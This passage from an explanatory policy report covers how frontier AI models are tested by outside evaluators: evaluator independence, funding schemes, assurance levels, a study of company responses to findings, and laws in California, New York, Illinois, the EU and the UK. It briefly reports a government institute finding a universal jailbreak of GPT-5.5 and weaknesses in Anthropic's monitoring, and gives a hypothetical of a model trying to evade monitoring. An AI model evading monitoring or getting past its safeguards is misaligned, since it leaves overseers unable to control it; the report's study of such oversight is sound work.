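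Peer review is too slow for most pre-release tests. AISI published its Zero Energy findings less than three weeks after it finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas a journal would probably have taken months. A standing group of outside experts could read the test records in confidence and publish a short opinion more quickly. The NCSC did part of this job when it reviewed Zero Energy, but it belongs to the same government as AISI and reviewed the network's design, not AISI's conclusions from the results.

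### The international network

Government institutes also compare methods with one another. Ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that matches its narrower focus on how to measure AI. The United Kingdom is coordinating it in 2026.

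In December 2025, members met researchers and companies in San Diego, alongside a large AI conference. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the points they agreed on. Evaluators should decide what they want to find out before testing, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat a test, and check the records of test runs for faults. They should also consider different languages and cultures, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili.

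The network's members did not settle how much information to share about dangerous abilities, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole system as opposed to the model inside it. They also left open whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm. The network can only recommend answers because it has no power over its members. The United States belongs to a group that favours transparent, repeatable evaluations, yet it keeps the framework for its most important hacking tests secret.

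The network lets scientists from countries without a large AI industry take part in testing. Kenya, for example, has no frontier developer to negotiate with, but its researchers can help design tests in African languages and compare results with members that have early access to models.

### Testing in China

China is not a member of the network. One of its main testing bodies is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which has worked with an industry alliance on a series of AI safety benchmarks since 2024. Despite its name, CAICT is a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology rather than a national academy, which makes it closer to AISI than to the Royal Society.

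CAICT is also part of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. The association also includes Tsinghua University and other research organisations, so academic scientists are represented alongside state bodies.

Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a government security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. British and American developers face no such legal requirement. The assessment gives Chinese officials real power over releases, but the rules deal largely with illegal or politically unacceptable content, so a model can pass even if it is dangerously good at hacking.

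### What governments have and academies lack

The clearest difference between government testers and outside scientists is access to secret information. Much of the answer key for a test on nuclear weapons is classified, so a university group could ask a model the questions but could not lawfully mark the answers. The government can also use intelligence about what hostile groups are attempting to decide which abilities to test first.

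Secure facilities also matter, because a network on which models with no safeguards practise hacking needs strong isolation and constant monitoring. AISI had a large technical staff and help from the NCSC and still made a serious mistake. A national academy that tried to run such a test itself would first have to hire engineers.

Governments also have working systems on which to try models. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the NCSC and the science department are jointly exploring the use of frontier models to defend the British public sector. An academy can host scientists for an afternoon, as the Royal Society did with Llama 2, but it has no comparable networks to defend.

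The institutes' negotiated access to unreleased models is less secure than it looks, because it depends on companies' goodwill in both countries. Proposals to give the institutes legal powers would change that. For now, companies provide models early partly to stay on good terms with governments and partly because they benefit from the tests. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests that it finds the centre useful.

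National academies are more independent of ministers than government testing programmes are. No minister can move the Royal Society's staff to another department or appoint its president. If the Defense Department had disliked the US National Academies' 2025 biology report, it could have ignored the recommendations or declined to pay for another study, but it could not have kept the report from the public, whereas CAISI's results can go unpublished.

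An academy's freedom to publish is useful only when it has evidence to publish, and the biology committee could not see the results of secret government tests. One solution would be for academy members with security clearance to examine a government institute's methods and raw results, then publish an opinion on whether these support the institute's conclusions. The main difficulty would be getting a government to let them publish an unfavourable opinion.

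No national academy appears to have a formal role in any of the programmes described here. NIST's account of CAISSI's mandate mentions federal agencies, developers and evaluators, but no academy. Trump requested a report on the risks of AI from his advisory council, whose members the president chooses. The Federation of American Scientists, in its proposal for outside checks on the NSA, recommends federally funded research centres rather than the academies. The National Academies' biology report addressed its main recommendation on evaluation to the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute, but neither had to follow it.

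## Who pays, who chooses the testers and who may publish

A government institute can test models without taking a developer's money, but in Britain and the United States it still needs the developer's permission to see an unreleased one. A consulting firm may get that permission easily because the developer is also its business partner. Both might call themselves independent. Readers can judge that claim more easily if they know who selects the evaluator, who pays, who sets the scope, who controls publication, and what happens to an evaluator who reports bad news.

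### The parts of independence

The table gives the usual answers for four arrangements, though individual contracts differ.

| | Contractor the developer hires | Non-profit with free access | Government institute | Academy committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | The developer | The developer, by inviting it | The government, but the developer must agree to give access | The academy |
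| Who pays | The developer | Mainly donors; the developer may supply computing | Taxpayers | The study's sponsor, often a government department |
| Who sets the scope | The developer | Both sides, by negotiation | Officials, within the access they negotiate | The academy and the sponsor |
| Who controls publication | Usually the developer | The non-profit, often subject to redactions | The government | The academy |
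| Possible cost of bad news | No further contracts | No further access | Less access, or trouble with ministers | No further studies from that sponsor |

A developer that dislikes a report can invite a different evaluator next time instead of complaining or suing, and the evaluator knows this while writing. This pressure is easy to overlook because it isn't written into any contract.

Free access also has a price. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, it depended on free use of OpenAI's models.

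The academy committee looks best in the table partly because it rarely tests unreleased models, so developers have little access to withdraw. If an academy began to rely on early access, it would have the same reason as METR to worry about losing it.

If a developer can choose which evaluation to publish, the public is more likely to read a favourable report on an unsafe model, even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose, as an invented example, that a competent evaluator has a 20% chance of missing the problem with an unsafe model. A developer that has to accept the first evaluator's report gets a favourable one 20% of the time. If it can ask three evaluators and publish only the most favourable report, and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 49% (1 − 0.8³). With five evaluators it is 67%.

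Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that couldn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses this history to argue that AI companies should not choose their own evaluators.

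### Current practice

Kalkar and colleagues use the term "independent verification organisation" for a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. Hardly any such bodies exist yet. Most outside evaluations of frontier models happen when a company volunteers for them or commissions and pays for them. In both cases, the company largely decides what outsiders test, who tests it, what becomes public and how to interpret the results.

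Kalkar and colleagues base this on earlier studies and news reports, not on their own survey of companies. All four work in AI evaluation, and Rumman Chowdhury's organisation helped run the Royal Society's exercise. They would probably benefit from a bigger market for evaluation, but *Frontier AI Auditing*, by a different group, describes much the same situation. Developers usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

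Kalkar and colleagues also worry about scope. A company might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the second use may need an outside check. Most current proposals focus on frontier developers and catastrophic risks. The field could therefore become very good at answering developers' questions but have little to offer an employer who wants to know whether the model treats applicants fairly.

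According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team employee-like access in October, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

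A right to redact is much narrower than a veto, but it can still leave readers with a conclusion they cannot check, as with much of METR's October assessment of AI research at Anthropic. Some redactions are necessary, but the company with the most to lose from a report also decides which parts are too sensitive to publish.

Kalkar and colleagues would give each report in full to the company and an oversight body, and also to regulators and courts if the company had to correct something. The public would get a standard statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. The company could dispute a finding before a second group of evaluators, but any unresolved disagreement would stay on the record. Evaluators could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company would gain less by withholding information.

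### Accenture at Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture, a large consulting firm, would embed evaluators inside Anthropic. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Faculty will red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI, which research organisations like METR have less of.

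Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work, an average of at least $200 million a year from each. That is roughly twice the combined annual budgets of AISI and its American counterpart. Not all of the money will go on testing Anthropic's models, but one developer and its partner can evidently outspend the British and American governments on evaluation.

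Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic selected the evaluator and will pay it directly. In announcing the arrangement, Anthropic said that money from a pooled fund or the government would be better, but that neither source exists yet. It also acknowledged that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report their findings.

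The fee is probably a smaller problem than Accenture's sales of services built on Anthropic's models. Accenture is a very large firm and could survive the loss of one client. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two companies would form a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Stanciuc adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, they could hurt Accenture's sales as well as Anthropic's.

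The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators on the same day. Its signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the developer and no payment that depends on the findings. Accenture does not appear to meet the condition about other business. In October, Anthropic published its own criteria, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has a better case under these criteria, though it is debatable whether a firm with a business group devoted to Claude is operationally independent of Anthropic.

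Accountants faced a similar conflict when they sold consulting services to the companies they audited. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling certain other services to those clients. Kalkar and colleagues want a comparable rule that would bar AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to companies they assess. The rule would also need to cover joint ventures, because Accenture's conflict comes largely from what it sells to other businesses.

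### AEF-1 and its gaps

The Forum had already tried to write general rules. Transluce's *Governance* says that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. On 4 December 2025, the Forum published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a standard with a checklist, so readers of an evaluation can ask which conditions it met. AEF-1's guidance on financial interests, which Kalkar and colleagues call strong, says that people should not take part in evaluating a company if they or their immediate family own shares in it.

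Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard is far too weak. He illustrates its gaps with an imaginary man who co-founds an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. Their father has invested in the company, and the father's charity funds the evaluator. While the man is assessing the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

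According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1's employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose if a competitor owns part of it, but does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling it. Donors may also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Most of these gaps look fixable. The Forum could require evaluators to disclose any work for a developer in, say, the past two years, and to withdraw if they are discussing a job with the company. Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to meet. An evaluator has a reason to please the developer as long as the developer decides whom to invite next time. A checklist that evaluators fill in cannot remove that reason, so someone other than the developer would have to choose the evaluators.

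A few days earlier, Bak-Coleman had criticised the Forum's members in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), which traced connections among AI companies, charities and the Forum's twelve member organisations. Some billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move among all three. For example, the head of Guidelight, one of the organisations he discusses, used to be a policy adviser at OpenAI. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. OpenAI chose both organisations for its first embedded assessments, so they are not entirely separate checks on the company.

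Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR considers whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in an assessment. Bak-Coleman thinks such an outsider would. He asks how people would react if oil investors funded the charities that support an evaluator of BP and Shell.

Bak-Coleman's evidence shows that the ties exist, but not that any of them changed a finding. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, for example, was unflattering to OpenAI. Still, the public sees only the findings that evaluators publish, and he is concerned with both whether people can trust the system and whether anyone has abused it.

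Shared beliefs could also distort the work in the opposite direction. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, about an ideological "monoculture" among evaluators and company staff. People who entered the field because they fear catastrophe may look very hard for signs of it and miss more ordinary harms, a problem that disclosing shareholdings would not address.

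### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes labelling audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). These are different from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator is allowed to see.

| Level | What it means | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice; the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides | Proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
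| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, and a fuller range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that none of its models has tried to evade monitoring during internal use. An auditor at the lowest level might read transcripts that the developer picked. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview staff and examine how the company keeps and searches its records. An AAL-4 audit would have to show that the developer could not have deleted or forged the relevant transcripts. METR's team at OpenAI did not have enough access to show this.

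The labels would help readers who now see only that an outsider "reviewed" a model. They would also make it harder for a company to present a short test of one product as an audit of the whole company. Auditors would state the assumptions behind their conclusions, and the conclusions would lapse automatically once those assumptions no longer held, for instance after a major change to the model.

However, an auditor that graded its own work could inflate the label. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw the accreditation an auditor would need to work. The government would have the final say over the body's standards. The paper also recommends standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Several of its authors work for organisations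 that could become auditors, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they were partly designing a market for their own services.

### A clearinghouse and a pooled fund

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, oversee their work and decide which auditor to send to which company. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the auditors. The federation also wants steady funding for new auditing firms.

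An auditor in this system could report bad news about one developer without losing its next assignment, because the clearinghouse would make the assignments. By contrast, public companies in the United States still choose and pay their financial auditors, and a separate board inspects the auditors' work.

This arrangement is weak because developers could opt out. Suppose five of them each pay $20 million a year. If one leaves after a harsh audit, the clearinghouse loses a fifth of its income. The auditor is protected from the developer's displeasure, but the clearinghouse has a reason to keep its biggest payers happy. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has a similar weakness. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still depends on Meta for further funding.

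Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory. American drug companies already pay fees that fund the government's review of their clinical trials, and a law could require AI companies to pay into a fund in the same way. An evaluation would then go through these steps:

1. Interested evaluators submit a plan that names the model version, the question, the methods and the evidence they need.
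2. A committee whose members serve fixed terms and declare their conflicts rejects unqualified bidders, then compares the others, partly on price. It may rotate assignments among them.
3. The company can object to the chosen evaluator because of a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but it cannot name a replacement.
4. The evaluator carries out the plan and records any changes. An arbitrator settles disputes over access.
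5. The fund pays at agreed stages, such as delivery of the evidence, whatever the result.

The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block its use, so a doubtful result could be checked again even if none of them wanted it to be.

Tech Policy Press has published another plan for a common fund, which would be managed independently, partly to avoid the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool their money. All three plans would make an evaluator's income depend less on a developer's opinion of the evaluator. But an assigned evaluator would still need access to the model, and the developer could refuse access unless the law required it.

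### People, newcomers and politics

A clearinghouse would need qualified evaluators to send. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool as small and overlapping heavily with developers' staff and contractors. An August article in Fortune was more optimistic, arguing that METR, Apollo, SecureBio, cybersecurity firms and the big audit firms already have much of the expertise, but that the field lacks a system that requires and rewards its use. Both could be right. A few organisations know how to do this work but could not suddenly audit every major release, and steady demand would give others a reason to train people.

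Excluding everyone who has worked for a developer would make the shortage much worse and remove the people who know where a company might hide a problem. Disclosure and cooling-off periods are more practical, but they address financial ties better than friendships or habits of thought. Kalkar and colleagues suggest also testing the evaluators, as forensic laboratories test their analysts. An evaluator would receive a simulated case among its normal work without knowing which one it was, so that it would not behave differently because it was being tested.

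Accreditation could shut out newcomers, especially if established evaluators write the rules. The plan in Tech Policy Press, for example, would require a proven record in red-teaming. A new university group might be unable to build that record without access to models, or to get access without accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues would accredit evaluators for particular kinds of work, require less paperwork from small organisations, let specialists join a larger team and set aside grants for new entrants. These measures would help, although a committee worried about a dangerous release would still prefer an evaluator it already knew.

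Officials have begun to write rules for external evaluators. A law that California passed in September 2026 lets evaluators apply to a state agency for official status, but does not require developers to use them. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop that the EU's AI Office held about evaluators' qualifications and independence. Early accreditation would have to be modest, because the field has no agreed way to certify individual evaluators and few validated methods to test them on.

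Public funding or control can bring political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists expects recent Supreme Court decisions to weaken the independence of federal agencies, yet it still wants a federal clearinghouse. It argues that Congress can still give agencies a useful role in overseeing private auditors. This division of labour is reasonable because an official who disliked a finding would have to act against an outside organisation instead of ordering a subordinate to keep quiet. But an official who could withdraw auditors' accreditation could still put strong pressure on them.

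Two federal proposals from the summer of 2026 would have evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department or its testing centre, then called CAISI. But officials there have reportedly been answering informally to the White House. Kalkar and colleagues say the accrediting body need not belong to the government. Their example is ABET, a non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees through expert review, published criteria and formal appeals. Compulsory fees could protect such a body from sudden budget cuts, though someone would still have to approve its budget.

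### Whether an academy could do it

None of these proposals appears to give a national academy the job of selecting or accrediting evaluators. The federation favors a new federal body, and *Frontier AI Auditing* favors a new non-profit. Kalkar and colleagues would allow an existing institution to do this but do not name an academy.

Besides its independence from developers and ministers, an academy would have the advantage of experience in choosing expert committees, so selecting the members of the committee that assigns evaluators would be close to its normal work. Its conflict-of-interest checks are imperfect, as the dispute over the US National Academies' drug-pricing committee showed, but few AI organisations publish conflict-of-interest procedures as detailed.

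Accrediting evaluators would be a bigger change for academies. An academy would have to inspect evaluators regularly, investigate complaints, hear appeals and sometimes put an organisation out of business. Academies are used to giving advice that others may ignore, so they would need new staff and probably legal authority. An academy would also find it awkward to review the findings of evaluators it had accredited, because a serious mistake by one of them would cast doubt on its own judgement.

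A national academy could more easily judge testing methods than individual models. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, far too often for an academy to study each one, but a good review of a testing method could remain useful through several releases. Kalkar and colleagues want independent reviews of what each kind of AI test can establish, similar to those in forensic science. In 2009, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that no forensic method except nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person with high certainty. An accrediting body could use a similar study of AI tests to decide which methods to accept.

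## What companies and lawmakers do with the findings

The developer usually decides what to do about the results of external tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its members have an internal team assess first whether a model has a dangerous ability, and then whether the safeguards against it are good enough. Outsiders can contribute evidence at both stages.

Companies have been more willing to promise to share test results than to have outsiders repeat the tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy at the time 90% for sharing results with the public, the government, and its own staff and board. It gave the policy 50% for third-party replication, because Anthropic promised to publish material about its tests and ask experts for their views but did not require outsiders to repeat them. Neither score covers what the company should do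 if an outsider's result contradicts its own.

### The Belfer Center study

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, counts how often companies visibly act on outsiders' findings. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, which the researchers then narrowed down.

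| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that may show a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Those that also met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Those without a specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response | 154 |

The largest cut, from 1,120 to 211, removed reassuring results and findings that nobody could trace to a particular model or company. Industry-wide trends, such as those in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, give no single developer a specific finding to respond to.

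The researchers used the developers' own public safety frameworks to decide what counted as a hazard. This was fair, since the companies had listed those risks themselves, but it leaves out harms that the frameworks don't cover, probably including the false health claims that students got from Llama 2 at the Royal Society. Kalkar and colleagues cite earlier work showing that evaluators already focus more on what text models can do than on how people interact with them or how they affect society.

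The researchers fixed the criteria for significant risk in advance, so they could not adjust them afterwards to get a more striking result. For each of the 179 findings that met the criteria, they looked for a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly connected to the finding. They found one for only 25 findings. The other 154 make up the 86% in the study's headline result.

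Governments did little better than companies. The researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and binding action for only one.

### Silent fixes and empty ones

The 86% figure measures how often companies failed to respond in public. It can overstate the share of problems they ignored, because companies have reasons to fix a fault without announcing the fix or crediting whoever found it. An announcement can help attackers find the fault, especially if some customers still use the old version. It can also embarrass the company or be used against it in a lawsuit.

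In the Australian-led team's tests, ChatGPT readily wrote health disinformation in 2023 but wrote none in late 2025. The tests cannot show whether OpenAI made the change because of the 2023 study, for some other reason, or as a side effect of general improvements. Without a statement from OpenAI, a researcher applying the Belfer Center's definition would have to record that the company did not respond, even though ChatGPT had improved.

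OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face investigation would also fall short, for the opposite reason. The company publicly said METR's assessment had informed its own analysis, but that acknowledgement alone is not a mitigation.

The share of unfixed problems would fall below half only if companies had quietly fixed at least 65 of the 154. This is possible, but there is no public evidence of it. Companies could easily provide some by publishing a list of the findings they have received and resolved, with the technical details removed.

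A publicly documented fix may also fail. The study counts a success when the company has announced a specific mitigation, whether or not an outsider has tested it. Some of the 25 successes may therefore be partial repairs, or may have stopped one method of attack but not a similar one.

Other features of the sample could push the figure in either direction:

- If an evaluator reports a fault privately and the developer fixes it before release, neither may ever publish it. The study would then miss a success.
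- The same is true of failures that a contract or a government keeps secret. CAISSI, for instance, has stopped publishing its research.
- Developers had little time to respond to findings from the summer of 2026.
- A developer cannot repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, although it can improve the next version.

Some of the coding also depends on judgement. If an evaluator shows that a model will help with ten kinds of cyberattack and the company blocks the seven most dangerous, readers might disagree about whether that response is proportionate. Casper also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues for much more outside scrutiny, so he already had a position on the subject. None of this makes the count wrong, and the researchers' conclusion is suitably narrow. They found limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in a way that others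 can attribute and verify.

The count of one binding action is a poor measure of how much testing has influenced lawmakers. A legislature rarely passes a law because of one test. It may act after dozens of findings and a few frightening news stories, and the law's text will not cite any of them. Still, the count suggests that an individual finding almost never leads directly to an official order.

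Companies sometimes act quickly. Before METR announced David Rein's work, Anthropic had repaired some of the weaknesses he found in its monitoring. The repairs were probably easier because he was working inside the company. There is less sign of progress at Meta, where Llama 4 still produced health disinformation for most of the Australian-led team's prompts.

### The GPT-5.5 case

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 after AISI had tested both its hacking ability and its safeguards. AISI considered it the world's most capable model on individual hacking tasks. It could also complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, a model of similar ability, but OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to the general public and relied on safeguards to refuse dangerous requests from users it had not vetted.

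Those safeguards therefore mattered a great deal, but AISI got past them. It "found a universal jailbreak with six hours of expert red teaming", according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse, and a universal one works across many requests.

OpenAI said it had addressed the problem. It said that outside red-teaming campaigns it organised had confirmed that the version it launched blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. But OpenAI released the model although AISI could not properly run the tests it needed to check the final configuration.

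OpenAI's account may well be accurate. The company responded to the finding, and outsiders it chose tested the result. It also monitored requests and could ban suspicious accounts, so a user who got past the refusals might still have been caught. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, accepted that GPT-5.5 might be perfectly safe to release, but objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for it.

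OpenAI's evidence is also incomplete, because blocking every verified jailbreak covers only those that somebody has already found and confirmed. AISI's experts had needed less than a working day to find a universal jailbreak in the earlier configuration. Judging the repair would require giving people of similar skill at least as long to look for another in the new configuration. OpenAI's red-teamers may have done this, but the result would have been more convincing from the AISI team that beat the earlier safeguards.

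The case also shows why readers shouldn't infer too much from the Belfer Center's categories, since a company can respond promptly and publicly without outsiders being able to tell whether the response worked. In its playbook, published about a month after the release, OpenAI describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about a model's abilities and safeguards, a description that allows a developer to release a model while some of the evidence is missing.

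### What the laws require

A law could require a developer to let outsiders test its models, to report what they find, or to act on the findings. Most existing rules focus on reporting.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, though a developer that used none could comply by saying so. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but an evaluator's discovery of a weak safeguard does not necessarily count as an incident.

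SB 53 could still help in a case like GPT-5.5. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. A company that announced a repair it never made would therefore be taking a legal risk. But the law would not have required OpenAI to let AISI repeat its tests.

The state had reasons to be cautious about compulsory testing. Some commenters on a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote before the law passed, pointed out that third-party evaluation was immature, lacked standards, and was hampered by evaluators' trouble getting access to models. Others thought that companies were already doing more voluntarily than the draft recognised. California has since created an official status for evaluators, as the previous section described, but does not require developers to use them. Ziosi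 and twelve co-authors argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, that how the state carries out SB 53 will affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Like SB 53, the act relies mainly on disclosure.

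Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, and their usefulness will depend on what the auditors examine. In April, Transformer described an earlier Illinois bill as a way to verify that companies complied with their own safety policies. An auditor who checked only compliance could give a good report to a company that followed a weak policy. An annual audit would also come too late to influence most releases, since the leading developers release new models every couple of months.

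None of the three state laws appears to require a developer to respond to a particular finding by an outside scientist. California's comes closest, because it requires a developer to follow its own framework. A developer whose framework promised a response to every serious finding within 30 days would have to provide one, but the law doesn't require frameworks to include that promise.

The European Union has the strongest combination of rules. Signatories to its Code of Practice generally have to bring in outside evaluators and give them the access described earlier. They must also decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before going ahead with it. They should take the evaluators' results into account when deciding, but they can still interpret an unwelcome result in their own favour.

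Under the AI Act itself, a scientist's warning can lead to a binding order. A panel of independent experts can alert the European Commission's AI Office to a model that may pose a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can then evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, but the alert does not compel it to act. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns, the Commission can request that the developer reduce the risk, and it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn. It can fine a developer that does not comply. These powers matter more for outside testers than the Code's promise of access, because they don't leave the final decision to the company.

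A proposed US federal measure would require AI companies to submit their technology to third-party safety reviews. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive has endorsed it. The endorsement is useful, but a company can welcome audits and still resist a rule that would let an auditor's finding delay a release.

### The Commons committee's report

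A committee of British MPs published a report on AI safety on the same day as the Belfer Center study. Its inquiry began in October with evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said they had left over safety concerns. The committee then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind and asked how the companies worked with AISI, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). AISI and senior officials gave evidence last.

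*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises AISI but finds that voluntary cooperation guarantees very little. Companies do not have to show AISI a model before release, tell it about incidents, or act when AISI's assessment of a model is worse than their own. The GPT-5.5 case came close to that last situation, but AISI lacked the evidence to reach a final assessment.

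The committee identifies ten gaps in British policy and calls on the government to close each of them. Four bear directly on outside testing:

- **Access.** The government has no statutory power to obtain a model for testing.
- **Verification.** Nobody independent has to check a developer's safety claims.
- **Evidence before release.** Developers need not show that a model is safe before they release it.
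- **Power to stop.** The government cannot restrict or halt a model's deployment.

The committee was right to treat these as separate gaps. If Parliament gave AISI only a power of access, companies could still release models that had failed its tests, while ministers with only a power to stop releases would have to use it without reliable evidence. The committee also wants developers to have a statutory duty to prevent harm, which could make it harder for them to ignore a warning. It thinks the government should decide which risks are acceptable, informed by scientific institutions and answerable to Parliament. National academies could therefore advise on the thresholds, though the committee's summary does not name them.

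British law would have limited reach because, as the committee acknowledges, most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model there, but a developer might then launch months late or not at all. Companies forced to give access might also share less about anything the law did not cover. The committee says voluntary cooperation has made AISI's work possible and wants to protect it, so any new power would need to be a fallback for when cooperation fails.

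The government has not yet formally replied. It normally has two months, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) notes about its own recommendations, so an answer is due in mid-January 2027. Before the report came out, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was considering "the full range of potential interventions", but did not commit it to any of them.

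The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, went further on 30 November, when he took questions from a group of senior MPs that included Byrne. He set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good. For independent verification, outside experts, perhaps working inside the companies, would check whether developers were managing risks effectively. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript. The day before, AISI had written to Burnham to warn that AI abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it stressed how uncertain this was.

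Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that he had spoken to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry wanted governments to intervene. He did not promise a law on access or verification. He presented the principles as the start of an international conversation before Britain takes over the G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, also focuses on getting countries to act together. A common rule would deal with the problem of reach, but it could take years to negotiate.

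### How nuclear inspectors follow up a finding

Inspectors in older industries can usually expect a company to reply. The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and following up could make AI companies more consistent. American nuclear power is a good example of how such procedures work.

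The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every commercial reactor in the United States and keeps inspectors permanently at the operating plants. When they find a problem, the process usually runs like this:

1. The NRC rates the finding by its importance for safety, from green (very low) through white and yellow to red (high).
2. For a significant violation, it sends the company a formal notice. The company must reply in writing, usually within 30 days.
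3. In the reply, the company accepts or disputes the violation. It explains the cause, what it has already done, what it will do next and when it will be back in compliance.
4. After a white finding or worse, inspectors return to check that the company has understood the cause and dealt with it.
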